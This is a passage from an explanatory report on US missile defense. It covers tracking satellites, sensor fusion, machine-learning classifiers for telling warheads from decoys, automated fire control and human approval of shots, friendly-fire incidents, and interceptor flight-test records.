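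Tranche 1 is the first batch meant for real use. Raytheon had a contract for seven of its 39 tracking satellites but withdrew after underestimating how much software they needed. The first launch slipped from September 2024 to September 2025, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Development Agency Faces Challenges Scaling its Growing Constellation*. The first two launches carried only relay satellites, and the third had to wait until 2026 because software was not ready, Machi reported in *Software Readiness Issue Pushes Next SDA Launch To 2026*.

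The tracking satellites, which the agency had planned to start launching in early 2026, need relay satellites to deliver their data in time to be useful. By July 2026 the agency had 63 relay satellites in orbit, half the planned number, but had not yet proved the laser links between them (Space Daily, *On July 16, 2026, a Falcon 9 carried 21 more satellites*, 2026). In August, checks on the new satellites were going faster after a slow start (Jewett, *SDA Director Says Constellation's Tranche 1 Checkouts Progressing Faster*, 2026), and another 21 relay satellites launched in October (Wall, *SpaceX launches 21 satellites to orbit for the US military*, 2026). The agency also ordered 36 more tracking satellites in July for up to $1.75 billion (Dinner, *Space Force orders 36 more Golden Dome missile-tracking satellites, for $1.75 billion*, 2026). It plans to reach full capability with Tranche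 3, which starts launching in 2029.

Pentagon officials told GAO that the most uncertain part of the Tracking Layer is the software that picks a target out of a cluttered background. Earlier warning satellites looked for bright plumes. The new ones have to find a dim, fast object while the satellite moves over the Earth, so clouds and coastlines also move across the image. The Space Development Agency replied that its Tranche 0 contractors had shown several times that their algorithms could suppress clutter for a range of targets. Machine learning should suit this job because the satellites constantly collect examples of empty background, but training data for decoys are much scarcer.

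### How sensor fusion works

An infrared satellite measures an object's direction precisely but not its distance, while a radar measures distance well and direction less well. Each Tracking Layer satellite produces a flat track of an object's position in the image, its motion and its brightness. A ground system combines tracks from satellites at different angles into one three-dimensional track. The simulations in *An Adaptive Spatial Target Tracking Method Based on Unscented Kalman Filter* instead pair one infrared satellite with one ground radar. Both approaches use the same basic tracking cycle.

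The software starts by predicting where each object will be when the next measurement arrives. This is easy for a warhead coasting through space, because gravity is nearly the only force on it. A glide vehicle can turn, and if it accelerates sideways at 2 g, it will be about 1 km off a straight-line prediction after ten seconds and about 35 km off after a minute.

Next, the software has to match each new measurement to an object. If two satellites each see ten dots, there are 100 possible pairings and only ten are right. A wrong pairing creates a false object or swaps the tracks of two real ones. Small errors in the sensors' clocks make this worse, because an object moving at 7 km per second travels 700 meters in a tenth of a second.

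Then the software updates the track by averaging the prediction and the measurement, giving more weight to whichever is more certain. Suppose the prediction is accurate to 400 meters and the measurement to 300. The best average gives the measurement 400² / (400² + 300²), or 64 percent of the weight, and the result is accurate to 240 meters, better than either input. This is the Kalman filter described earlier for the interceptor's guidance.

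Finally, one sensor hands the track over to another. In the Tracking Layer, satellites with a wide view are meant to find a missile, and satellites with a narrower view then follow it more precisely. The last handover is to the interceptor's seeker, which has to find the object roughly where the track puts it. If the track is wrong at this stage, every interceptor relying on it can miss, which is a common-cause failure.

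### What learning adds to tracking

Most of the learning research on glide vehicles concerns the prediction step. The conventional tool is the multiple-assumption filter, which many interceptors also use. In *A Hierarchical Adaptive Moment Matching Multiple Model Tracking Method*, Shao, Zheng and colleagues (2025) explain that a larger set of assumptions covers more maneuvers but takes more computing, and that existing filters badly handle the irregular measurement noise hypersonic flight produces. They propose a better-organized set of assumptions.

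A neural network can instead learn typical motion from recorded or simulated flights. In *A Novel Hypersonic Target Trajectory Estimation Method Based on Long Short-Term Memory*, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2024) trained a network that stores information about the track so far and learns which parts matter most for predicting the rest. *Advanced Prediction of Hypersonic Missile Trajectories with CNN-LSTM-GRU Architectures* (2025) combines three types of network for the same purpose. It cites at least seven earlier papers on neural networks that predict a hypersonic vehicle's path, and three on neural networks or similar methods that plan the vehicle's own path, a task for the attacker.

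Machine learning can narrow the range of paths a glide vehicle is likely to take. The vehicle loses speed in every turn and has to reach a worthwhile target, which limits its paths, and a neural network can rank the remaining ones based on past flights. But no program can calculate a turn the vehicle has not yet made, and an attacker who knows that the defender expects typical paths can choose an unusual one.

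Good satellite coverage with an ordinary tracking filter will probably work better than poor coverage with a sophisticated one, because it allows more frequent measurements. If a tracker assumes the vehicle flies straight, the error from a turn grows with the square of the time since the last measurement, so cutting the gap from a minute to ten seconds makes the error 36 times smaller. If the satellites and their data links work, AI can get more out of their data, and the defender gains several minutes that a ground radar could not provide, though the satellites would also be targets.

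### Warheads among decoys

Glide vehicles are hard to track, but they are also hard to hide among decoys because even the thin air at 30 km quickly slows a light balloon. Ballistic warheads are easy to track in space, but decoys can easily hide them there.

Even without decoys, a defender has to pick out the warhead from the booster stages and fuel tanks that travel with it, according to the summary of a 2010 study by JASON, a panel of scientists who advise the US government, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists. The American Physical Society lists several ways decoys make this harder. An attacker can make balloons that look like the warhead, hide the warhead inside a balloon so that it looks like the decoys, or make every object look different so that no single appearance marks the warhead.

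A defender therefore needs a classifier, a program that sorts objects into "warhead" and "decoy". Suppose ten missiles send ten warheads and 90 decoys. The classifier catches 90 percent of the warheads and wrongly flags 20 percent of the decoys:

0.9 × 10 + 0.2 × 90 = 9 + 18 = 27 objects to shoot at

Two thirds of the targets on the list are decoys, and one warhead is missing from it. If the attacker improves its decoys so that the classifier wrongly flags 60 percent of them as warheads, the list grows to 63 targets, of which 9 are warheads and 54 are decoys.

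If the defender fires two interceptors per object, it needs 54 at a 20 percent false-alarm rate and 126 at 60 percent. The Pentagon plans to fire four per object with its Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD), which raises those totals to 108 and 252. GMD has 44 interceptors. A classifier that cut the false-alarm rate from 60 percent to 20 would therefore help the defender far more than better steering.

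Adding interceptors doesn't help against the warhead the classifier misses, because none are aimed at it. With two shots at each object classified as a warhead and a single-shot kill probability of 0.7, about 1.8 warheads get through on average, which is the missed one plus 9 percent of the other nine. Firing two interceptors at all 100 objects would let only 0.9 through on average but would take 200 interceptors. Using the classifier therefore saves 146 interceptors but roughly doubles the number of warheads that get through.

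A classifier gives each object a score, and the defender can adjust this trade-off by choosing the score above which the system shoots. Missing one in ten warheads may be acceptable if they are conventional, but not if they are nuclear. If the classifier catches 90 percent of warheads, the chance that it flags every warhead in an attack of ten is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 percent. Raising that chance to 90 percent requires catching about 99 percent of warheads, and lowering the threshold that far also means flagging more decoys.

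### What the classifiers have achieved

Classifiers rely on physical differences that remain in a vacuum. A warhead usually spins steadily and wobbles like a top, while debris and light decoys tumble, so their infrared brightness and radar echoes flicker in different patterns. A heavy object also cools more slowly than a thin one. *Res-LK-SLR* (2024) treats infrared discrimination as classifying objects by how their brightness changes over time.

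Neural networks have scored well in published tests. On simulated radar echoes, one identified the type of motion (spinning, tumbling or two kinds of wobble) 97 percent of the time. On modeled infrared data, another reached 95 percent, and its accuracy rose as the record of each object got longer. As early as the late 1990s, a small neural network picked out the warhead in 97 percent of 90 simulated scenarios, with a false alarm in 5 percent. In the example above, a classifier that caught 97 percent of warheads and wrongly flagged only 5 percent of decoys would leave the defender about 14 objects to shoot at. Midcourse discrimination is still an open problem almost thirty years later, which suggests that simulated accuracy was never the main obstacle.

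GMD's kill vehicle has little time to tell a warhead from decoys. According to the American Physical Society's study, it sees the warhead and the objects around it as points of light only about a minute before impact, and can make out their shapes only in the last few seconds. The floating X-band radar that supports it has sharper resolution, but its beam is too narrow to watch several missiles at once. The newer radar in Alaska can follow many objects, but its longer wavelength gives less detail. Satellites may not make up for these limits. The Pentagon ended an earlier plan for low-orbit tracking satellites in 2013, after the National Academies had judged that they would be too far away to provide useful data for telling warheads from decoys. Newer satellites may do better, but picking a warhead out of a crowd of similar objects is a different task from finding a lone glide vehicle.

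The classifiers also depend on how well the simulations match the enemy's warheads and decoys. *Recurrent neural networks for discrimination of exo-atmospheric targets* (2019) describes a network trained to separate a warhead, a heavy decoy, a light decoy and debris, using infrared records simulated from models of each object's motion. In those models, light decoys and debris tumbled, while the heavy decoy moved like the warhead. The network beat several other methods, but it could only learn the differences in the models, and a real attacker decides how its decoys behave.

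### Nobody has the enemy's decoys

Radar researchers struggle to get training data even for friendly objects. Youssef, Schuette and colleagues list the difficulty and cost of obtaining data among the main challenges of identifying radar targets with machine learning, and note that published systems typically use hundreds to thousands of examples of each type. Data on ballistic targets is even harder to get, so researchers use simulations. *L1-Constrained Fractional-Order Gradient Descent for Axial Dimension Estimation of Conical Targets*, for example, tests its methods on echoes from a simulator that combines orbital motion with computed radar reflections.

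The military has better simulators, but it faces the same gap between simulated and real threats. According to a 2018 audit cited by the American Physical Society, the Missile Defense Agency developed its threat models in-house, without validation by the Defense Intelligence Agency. In 2021 the Pentagon's testing office found that the program's simulations lagged behind realistic threats in countermeasures, debris and raid size. Flight tests have done little to fill the gap because their decoys were easy to tell apart from warheads.

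The attacker has an advantage in secrecy. Decoys that look like warheads may need a flight test, which US sensors could observe. But the study group thinks indoor ground tests, which nobody would see, could be adequate for balloons that hide a warhead. A classifier's first data on such a balloon may then come from an attack.

The attacker has some uncertainty too, because it can't test its decoys against a classifier it has never seen. A cautious planner might doubt that they would work, but it is unclear whether that doubt would deter a launch.

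The American Physical Society concluded that the Missile Defense Agency has made little progress on telling warheads from decoys and that new interceptors will not solve the problem. Its study group expects US defenses against ICBMs to remain weak for the next 15 years. The agency disagreed when the first version of the study came out, according to Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022). The Pentagon's testing office credits GMD with the ability to stop a small number of missiles that use simple countermeasures. But Pentagon advisers have also treated the problem as fundamental. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation quotes an official report that calls the effect of firing at junk or decoys "dramatic and devastating".

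### Are several sensors harder to fool?

Supporters of the technology reasonably reply that a decoy has to fool every sensor at once. A balloon might match the warhead's radar echo but have the wrong temperature, or match both but wobble the wrong way. The National Academies made this argument in 2012 and proposed watching the objects for long periods with X-band radar, infrared and visible-light sensors together, and sending the combined data to the kill vehicle during its flight.

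Shooting only at objects that both a radar and an infrared classifier flag reduces false alarms, but it also misses more warheads. Suppose each classifier wrongly flags 60 percent of the good decoys in the example, and their errors are independent. Both then flag 36 percent of the decoys, so the defender shoots at about 32 of them instead of 54. But if each classifier catches 90 percent of the warheads, both flag only 81 percent, and the defender misses about two warheads instead of one.

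A learned fusion program can do better than this crude rule because it can weigh the raw readings instead of combining two yes-or-no results. A very warhead-like radar echo can then make up for a doubtful temperature. Combining readings this way is probably how AI can help most in telling warheads from decoys.

Combining radar and infrared data still relies on the sensors making different mistakes. When a warhead is inside a balloon, both sensors may be observing the balloon. A high-altitude nuclear explosion can also disrupt both at once. It leaves a cloud of ionized gas that distorts or blocks radar signals, and a bright infrared background that may hide the target from a kill vehicle.

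GMD is not yet a good test of sensor fusion, because it lacks continuous X-band coverage of the threat and has only a limited ability to combine its radar data with the kill vehicle's sensor data. The Next Generation Interceptor, which the Pentagon expects to have ready in 2028, should have a better data link. It will also carry several kill vehicles, so that one interceptor can attack several objects. A false alarm would then use up one kill vehicle instead of a whole interceptor, but a warhead that the classifier marked as a decoy would still not be attacked.

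## Does faster automated decision-making help the defender?

After sensors have a track and a classifier has picked out the warhead, someone still has to choose an interceptor and fire it. Software can make that choice in a second or two. The benefit depends on what the defender can do with the time saved, and in some engagements it can do very little.

### Two time budgets

Suppose a medium-range ballistic missile, like those Iran fires at Israel, is falling toward a battery at 3 km per second. The battery's radar detects it 300 km away, and the interceptor must hit it at least 20 km from the battery. The missile reaches that point 93 seconds after detection. An interceptor averaging 1 km per second needs 20 seconds to get there, so the battery must launch within 73 seconds of detection.

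In the earlier glide-phase example, a ground radar detects a vehicle flying at 2 km per second when it is 620 km away. An interceptor averaging 1.5 km per second must launch within 193 seconds of detection to meet the vehicle at least 100 km out. The step times below are illustrative round numbers.

| Step | Terminal | Glide phase | Can software shorten it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a steady track | 10 s | 20 s | Slightly, since the radar still needs several measurements |
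| Classify the object and predict its target | 5 s | 20 s | Yes |
| Choose interceptors | 10 s | 15 s | Yes |
| Approve the shot | 15 s | 30 s | Only if people approve less |
| Prepare and launch | 5 s | 10 s | Hardly, since this is mostly mechanical |
| **First launch** | **45 s** | **95 s** | |
| **Last useful launch** | **73 s** | **193 s** | |

If software does the classifying, choosing and approving in three seconds, the first launch moves up to 18 seconds in the terminal case and 33 in the glide case.

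In the terminal case, the earlier launch moves the interception from 41 km to 62 km out, provided the interceptor can reach that far. It does not give the defender a second try, because even an interceptor launched at detection would meet the missile at 75 seconds, two seconds after the latest useful time for a second launch. Only a longer-range sensor or a faster interceptor would change that.

Software helps more when many missiles arrive together. If ten come at once and an officer takes 15 seconds to approve each shot, there is time to approve only two. The officer could instead approve all ten shots with one decision, as long as software has prepared them in parallel.

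### Firing, checking and firing again

The main benefit of speed is that it can give the defender time to check whether an interceptor hit before firing another. Against ten missiles, with *p* = 0.7, the shoot-look-shoot method described earlier uses 13 interceptors on average, compared with 20 if the defender fires two at each missile without checking. On average, 0.9 missiles get through either way. With time for a third round, the defender would use about 14 interceptors and let 0.27 missiles through on average.

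Thirteen is an average, so a battery needs a few spares. Fifteen interceptors would cover both rounds about 95 percent of the time.

The saving in interceptors also depends on how accurately the defender can tell whether the first shot hit. If the sensors report one miss in five as a hit, the defender never fires a second shot at some surviving missiles, and the average number that get through rises from 0.9 to about 1.3. However, a defender who waits to see the first interceptor miss may be able to correct a bad track that would have made both interceptors miss if they had been fired together.

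The time left for checking depends on how early the defender detects the glide vehicle and how quickly it fires an interceptor. The table uses the same speeds and 100 km limit.

| Detection distance | Time left to check and relaunch, first launch at 95 s | Same, first launch at 33 s |
|---|---|---|
| 620 km (ground radar) | None | 2 s |
| 780 km | 10 s | 36 s |
| 980 km (radar on an aircraft) | 53 s | 79 s |

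Fast software makes the most difference in the middle row, where it makes an otherwise impractical check plausible. With a ground radar alone, the vehicle is too close for a second round at either decision speed. With a radar on an aircraft, even a slower crew has almost a minute to check. If the vehicle flew at 3 km per second, a defender relying on the ground radar could not fire a second round even if the first interceptor launched instantly.

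Launching the first interceptor 62 seconds sooner adds only 27 seconds for checking whether it hit, because an interceptor that leaves earlier has to fly farther to meet the vehicle. Each second saved before launch, whether through earlier warning or a faster decision, therefore adds about 0.43 seconds for the check. Shortening the kill assessment itself by a second gains the full second, so faster assessment helps more than twice as much as faster approval per second saved.

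Attackers can shorten a defender's warning time. Kuwait, Bahrain, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates had only 3 to 10 minutes to respond to Iranian attacks in 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's summary of a report by the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a think tank. Iran also struck radars in Qatar and Jordan that feed the region's missile defenses. Losing a distant radar can take away more time than faster software saves.

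### Matching interceptors to missiles

With several batteries and many missiles, the defender has to decide which interceptor goes to which missile. Operations researchers call this the weapon-target assignment problem. Each missile *j* has a value *V*, the damage it would do, and interceptor *i* has a probability *p* of destroying it that depends on the pairing. The best plan minimizes

Σ *V*ⱼ × Π (1 − *p*ᵢⱼ)

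where the product runs over the interceptors sent at missile *j*. It is the leakage formula again, weighted by damage and added up over the raid.

Choosing the best available shot each time can let through many more missiles than necessary. Suppose interceptor A has a 0.9 chance of stopping missile 1 and a 0.8 chance of stopping missile 2, while interceptor B has a 0.8 chance against missile 1 and only 0.1 against missile 2. Taking the best shot first sends A at missile 1 and leaves B with missile 2, so the expected number of missiles that get through is 0.1 + 0.9 = 1. Sending A at missile 2 and B at missile 1 reduces it to 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4.

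Checking every way to assign interceptors to missiles soon becomes impossible as their numbers grow, since 20 interceptors and ten missiles allow 10²⁰ assignments. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues (2026) write in *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems* that the basic formulation takes at least several tens of minutes to solve for 200 weapons and 200 targets, which is too long for a missile engagement.

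One newer method, column generation, starts with a short list of packages, each a set of interceptors for one missile, and finds the best combination. It then calculates which unlisted package would improve the plan, adds it and solves again, until no addition helps. Such methods can now handle more than 10,000 weapons and targets when all the targets are known at the start. For raids in which new missiles keep appearing, Pytlak and colleagues' method plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first, and then plans again.

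Learned methods do most of their computing before the battle: developers train a network on many simulated raids, and in combat it proposes which interceptors to assign to which targets almost immediately. Unlike an exact optimizer, the network cannot by itself show how far its plan is from the best possible one. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025) uses a large language model to make the assignments. Older methods usually assign interceptors before working out their flight paths, which can produce worse plans.

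When the missiles are much alike, the defender needs no sophisticated method to assign interceptors. *On the problem of assigning multiple interceptors over multiple aerial threats* (Hong, 2026) proves that for identical interceptors, identical threats and a single salvo, the best strategy is to spread the shots as evenly as possible. Random assignment, which is roughly what happens when batteries fire without coordinating, is worse. With 20 interceptors, ten missiles and a hit probability of *p* = 0.7 per interceptor, it would let 2.3 missiles through on average instead of 0.9. Much of the benefit therefore comes from connecting the batteries. *Distributed Marginal Return* (2026) proposes an algorithm that lets several units work out an assignment with little communication.

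*Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) models a defender that can fire a fixed number of interceptors per round and learns the results after each round. Against equally difficult threats, spreading the shots evenly is also best over several rounds, whether the goal is to clear the raid quickly, stop everything by a deadline or waste few shots. If some threats are harder to hit, rules that account for this do better, but the defender has to know which threats are harder. Against two unequal threats, the more time the defender has, the more its first round should concentrate on the harder one.

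The best-known evidence that AI can beat people at battle management comes from US Air Force experiments in 2025. According to the Air Force Test Center's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, AI tools drew up plans in under a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's plans were workable. People took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans were workable. These were general combat plans involving fuel, routes and the mix of forces, and Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) notes that Air Force training doesn't usually cover the scenario used. A tool that took close to a minute would use up most of the 73 seconds in the terminal example.

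In an earlier experiment, software only matched human accuracy. The Air Force Test Center's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. In one case, 70 percent of the recommendations were valid, and a single change to the algorithm would have raised the share above 90 percent. Such a flaw is easy to fix after an exercise, but in a battle it could affect every shot the software recommends.

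### What AI is supposed to do in Golden Dome

General Guetlein, who manages Golden Dome, said in August 2026 that the system needs AI to combine sensor data, pick the best weapon for each threat, fire it and assess the damage, according to Defense Daily's *Golden Dome’s Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI*. Operators would choose the amount of automation, "from none to fully automated". Guetlein was referring to the same adjustable automation in September when he spoke about keeping people in the loop in peacetime.

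Other officials have described a more limited role for AI. Marcia Holmes, a Golden Dome deputy, said AI would "help to rapidly present options to decision-makers", according to Breaking Defense's *To overcome Golden Dome affordability hurdle, DoD needs acquisition reform, AI* (2026). Defense News' *Army looks to artificial intelligence to enhance future Golden Dome* (2025) reported that the Army planned to begin by defining what human operators do at each terminal and to add autonomy after its 2026 tests.

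Defense One's *New Golden Dome details emerge from industry day* (2025) reports that Pentagon slides from an August 2025 industry day list an "AI-Enabled Fire Control Concept", which officials did not explain. At a symposium the same week, Dan Wald of the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton said smart fire control could cut a crew from a dozen people to two supervisors. Booz Allen later won a contract to prototype space-based interceptors.

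The Space Force is firm that missile defense needs AI but vague about its role. Space Systems Command's *Space Force’s Space Based Interceptor Program to Counter Growing Speed and Maneuverability* states that US defenses "must be integrated with Artificial Intelligence" and schedules a demonstration for 2028. It gives no accuracy standard and does not specify which decisions AI should make or how people should supervise it. The *Statement by General Michael A. Guetlein, Director of Golden Dome for America* (2026), written testimony for an April Senate hearing, describes the companies building the command system without mentioning AI.

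So far, Golden Dome has mostly demonstrated connections between systems. In March 2026, Guetlein said a live demonstration by nine companies had shown a command network "comparable" to existing Army and Missile Defense Agency systems, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Industry Consortium Conducts Live C2 Demonstration for Golden Dome*. The head of US Northern Command said the finished system would have to join a dozen or more separate command systems on one screen. The first large tests, one of them in June, checked the software and new links between sensors and weapons, DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reported. Officials have not published results on how well AI chose weapons or judged whether targets had been destroyed.

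Gopalaswamy and Dant argue that the government has bought sensors and is buying interceptors but has not yet bought the decision layer between them. The nine companies are evidence against the strongest version of that claim. But a network that carries data to a launcher still needs rules for when to fire, and the program has not published any.

### Friendly fire

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On March 23, one destroyed a British Tornado and killed both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and had received no friendly identification signal from it. The British inquiry found that the Patriot crew, which made the decision to fire, had about a minute to decide and that its training had emphasized firing early and trusting the system. The inquiry concluded that the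 system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed if the Patriot crew had waited. On April 2, a Patriot battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a missile and shot it down, killing its pilot.

Automation contributed to both losses, though Patriot followed written rules and did not use machine learning. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a war with heavy missile attacks, but over Iraq friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles. If a system correctly identifies 99.9 percent of friendly flights, and there are 1,000 such flights for every enemy missile, about half of the missiles it reports will be friendly aircraft.

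On March 1, 2026, three US F-15E fighters went down in Kuwait during Iranian attacks, and all six crew members survived. CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East, blamed Kuwaiti air defenses in its statement *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). Press reports soon said that the pilot of a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles at them. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) adds that video of one F-15E, flying straight and level before a fairly small explosion, is consistent with a heat-seeking missile from a fighter.

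The public evidence shows no role for AI in the shootdown, although a New Lines Magazine commentary, *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026), connected the two. If the press reports are right, a person made the decision in a crowded sky just after Iranian drones had entered Kuwaiti airspace. Later that year, on December 4, the US lost an F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz after another US aircraft incorrectly targeted it, according to CENTCOM's preliminary assessment in Arab Times' *CENTCOM Says US F-16 Loss Near Strait of Hormuz Was Caused by* (2026). Human approval therefore does not guarantee against friendly fire, and better automated identification could prevent some of these losses.

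### Trust and false tracks

Crews can trust automation too little as well as too much. Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, reports that the Air Force will need new doctrine, training and permissions before leaders and operators are comfortable with AI agents. A crew that doubts every recommendation loses the time the software saved. Accepting every recommendation also adds a delay, and it catches no errors. Human approval improves safety when crews have information the software lacks, such as a radio call from a returning aircraft, and enough time to use it.

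An enemy can also try to create false missile tracks by deceiving the sensors or breaking into the network. If a battery automatically fires two interceptors at every credible track, it will use 20 on ten false ones. Checking between rounds may not help, because if a false track continues after the first shot, the software could classify the shot as a miss and fire again. Sensor fusion makes a convincing fake harder to create, since data from several sensors have to match. But if a false track enters the shared picture, every connected battery may respond to it, which is a common-cause failure. Gopalaswamy and Dant add that an enemy could learn what makes Golden Dome shift toward automation and then cause that shift on purpose.

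### Who approves the shot?

A person "in the loop" approves each shot, while a person "on the loop" supervises and can stop the system. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, argues that interception needs a person on the loop or even less human control. SecurityWeek reports that he described a scenario in which the United States has 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. He said a human operator might be unable to pick out the target, and an automatic response would carry little risk because it would happen in space.

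The same scenario came up in the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic, which bars the use of its models with autonomous weapons. *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Michael was outraged by the answer Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave when asked whether the company would help stop incoming missiles. But Michael later told Pirate Wires that Anthropic had been open to automation for missile defense. By that account, interceptors were not the main point of disagreement.

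Michael's argument is stronger for some interceptions than others. No aircraft fly in space, so the Patriot mistakes could not recur there, although a system could still mistake a satellite launch for an attack. At lower altitudes, friendly aircraft and enemy missiles fly in the same airspace. An unwanted interception can do serious harm, but automating interception is a smaller step than automating nuclear retaliation.

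The time argument is also weaker than it first appears. In the terminal example, with software doing the other work, a 15-second approval for the whole raid delays the launch from 18 to 33 seconds, still well before the 73-second deadline. The defender gets only one round either way. In the glide example with detection at 780 km, a 30-second approval cuts the time for checking from 36 seconds to 23. Approving each missile separately in a large raid would take too long, and boost-phase interception leaves even less time.

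Gopalaswamy and Dant propose writing the rules in advance and practicing them, as Israel's Home Front Command does with public warnings. A radar detection there can set off an alert within seconds without a human decision. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because a false alert sends people to shelters while a false interception can kill an aircrew. Rules for interceptors would need to set out where the system may fire by itself, which tracks it must leave alone, and who can change the level of automation, which people can decide before a raid begins.

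## What do missile defense tests show?

Most of the calculations so far used 0.7 as a round figure for the chance that one interceptor hits. Apart from combat, flight tests are the main public evidence on the actual chance. The US Missile Defense Agency counted 92 hits in 112 hit-to-kill attempts between 2001 and August 2021, or 82 percent. That average covers several systems, and the agency's counting rules vary between them.

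### The record and its counting rules

These figures come from the Missile Defense Agency's *Ballistic Missile Defense Intercept Flight Test Record* (2021).

| System | Hits and attempts to August 2021 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD), since 1999 | 12 of 19 | 63% |
| Aegis with SM-3, since 2002 | 36 of 45 | 80% |
| Aegis with SM-6, since 2015 | 4 of 6 | 67% |
| THAAD, since 2006 | 16 of 16 | 100% |
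| Patriot with PAC-3, since 2001 | 31 of 36 | 86% |

The SM-3 collides with its target in space, while the SM-6 works inside the atmosphere and carries an explosive warhead. The agency publishes a single Aegis total of 44 hits in 55 attempts, which also includes an older missile, the SM-2, that hit in all four of its attempts. The Patriot line is the agency's overall total minus its total for GMD, Aegis and THAAD. An older tally of 57 percent for GMD, 77 percent for Aegis and 100 percent for THAAD is out of date.

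Several later tests also succeeded. GMD hit an intermediate-range target in December 2023, its 13th intercept, according to American Machinist's *US Missile Defense Reports Successful Missile Intercept* (2023). The U.S. Pacific Fleet (2023) announced that a salvo of two SM-6s intercepted a medium-range missile in March 2023, after a 2021 test had failed. Another SM-6 succeeded a year later, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2024).

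The Missile Defense Agency's counting rules are fair in one respect. The agency excludes tests in which the target malfunctions and no interceptor launches, but it counts a failure when a faulty interceptor never leaves its silo. It calls the excluded events "no-tests," and THAAD has had four.

Salvos make the record more confusing. The Missile Defense Agency listed GMD at 10 of 18 in December 2018 and at 12 of 19 after one more test, in March 2019. The agency fired two interceptors in that test and seems to have counted two hits but only one attempt. If each test counts once, GMD had 11 successes in 19 tests by 2021 and 12 in 20 after December 2023. THAAD's 16 hits came from 14 tests because two of the tests had two targets each, but for each of those the agency counted two attempts as well as two hits.

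### How much can 20 tests show?

Twenty tests leave a wide range of possible hit rates. If every test had the same underlying chance of success, a standard estimate of the range, the Wilson interval, is

(*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p̂* is the observed success rate, *n* is the number of tests, and *z* is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. With *p̂* = 0.6 and *n* = 20, the interval runs from 39 to 78 percent. The agency's own count of 13 successes in 20 tests gives an interval of 43 to 82 percent.

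That range makes a large difference to how many warheads get through. If the defender fires four interceptors at a warhead and their misses are independent, the warhead gets through about 14 percent of the time at a 39 percent hit rate and about 0.2 percent of the time at a 78 percent hit rate. Both hit rates are consistent with the test results.

THAAD's perfect test record leaves less doubt, but the same formula still puts its hit rate anywhere from 81 percent up. If defenders fire two THAAD interceptors at each missile, anywhere from almost none to nearly 4 percent of the missiles might get through.

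The GMD system also changed over the 20 tests, which the interval doesn't account for. The early tests used prototypes. Since 2006 the agency has used interceptors configured like the deployed ones, and seven of the ten tests since then succeeded. Those ten tests are more relevant, but the smaller sample gives an even wider interval, from 40 to 89 percent.

Nobody outside the Chinese and Russian governments can calculate a hit rate for either country, because neither publishes a full list of attempts and failures. China's defense ministry has announced several successful midcourse intercepts since 2010, including ones in February 2021, June 2022 and April 2023. Russia's defense ministry said in July 2021 that its new S-500 system had hit a high-speed ballistic target. These announcements show that both countries have active programs.

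### Are the tests scripted?

Critics of the Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) program say it tests interceptors under conditions an enemy would never provide. For example, in GMD's first successful intercept, in 1999, data from the test range guided the interceptor close to its target, according to CSIS's *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System*.

Later tests were more demanding, but a crew always knows roughly when to expect a target, because the range first has to clear ships and aircraft from the area. The agency has sometimes withheld the exact time, and it said that the soldiers in a July 2017 THAAD test did not know when the target would launch. This only partly solves the problem, because a crew on alert for one missile on one day faces different conditions from a crew that has been on duty for weeks.

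The tests have also used few targets. An October 2012 exercise used five at once, three ballistic missiles and two cruise missiles. It was the largest and most complex missile defense test the United States had run at the time, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported, and its SM-3 interceptor missed. In an October 2023 raid test, an Aegis ship engaged two short-range ballistic missiles, according to Williams (2023), a Navy admiral's statement to Congress. By comparison, Iran fired more than 100 ballistic missiles at Israel in one night in April 2024.

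The most authoritative criticism comes from the Pentagon's own testing office, DOT&E. Its *Missile Defense System (MDS)* report for fiscal year 2025 found that flight tests, ground tests and simulations had all used too narrow a variety of countermeasures, jamming, raid sizes and debris from earlier intercepts. DOT&E wrote that the Missile Defense Agency often designs a flight test to demonstrate one new capability rather than to resemble combat. Enemies are also developing missiles faster than the agency is developing targets that imitate them. One test in June 2025 was closer to combat. A Patriot battery shot down a maneuvering target that carried jamming equipment, though the target imitated an aircraft or cruise missile rather than a ballistic missile.

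The agency answers its critics in two ways. First, it says its hardest tests are realistic. Vice Admiral Jim Syring, then its director, said a May 2017 GMD test replicated a threat the agency was really worried about, according to Defense Daily's *Missile Defense Head Explains Test Success, Relation To Realistic Threat*. Second, it says critics misunderstand the purpose of flight tests. The agency uses them to check its computer models, then uses the models to study raids and decoys that it could never afford to test in flight.

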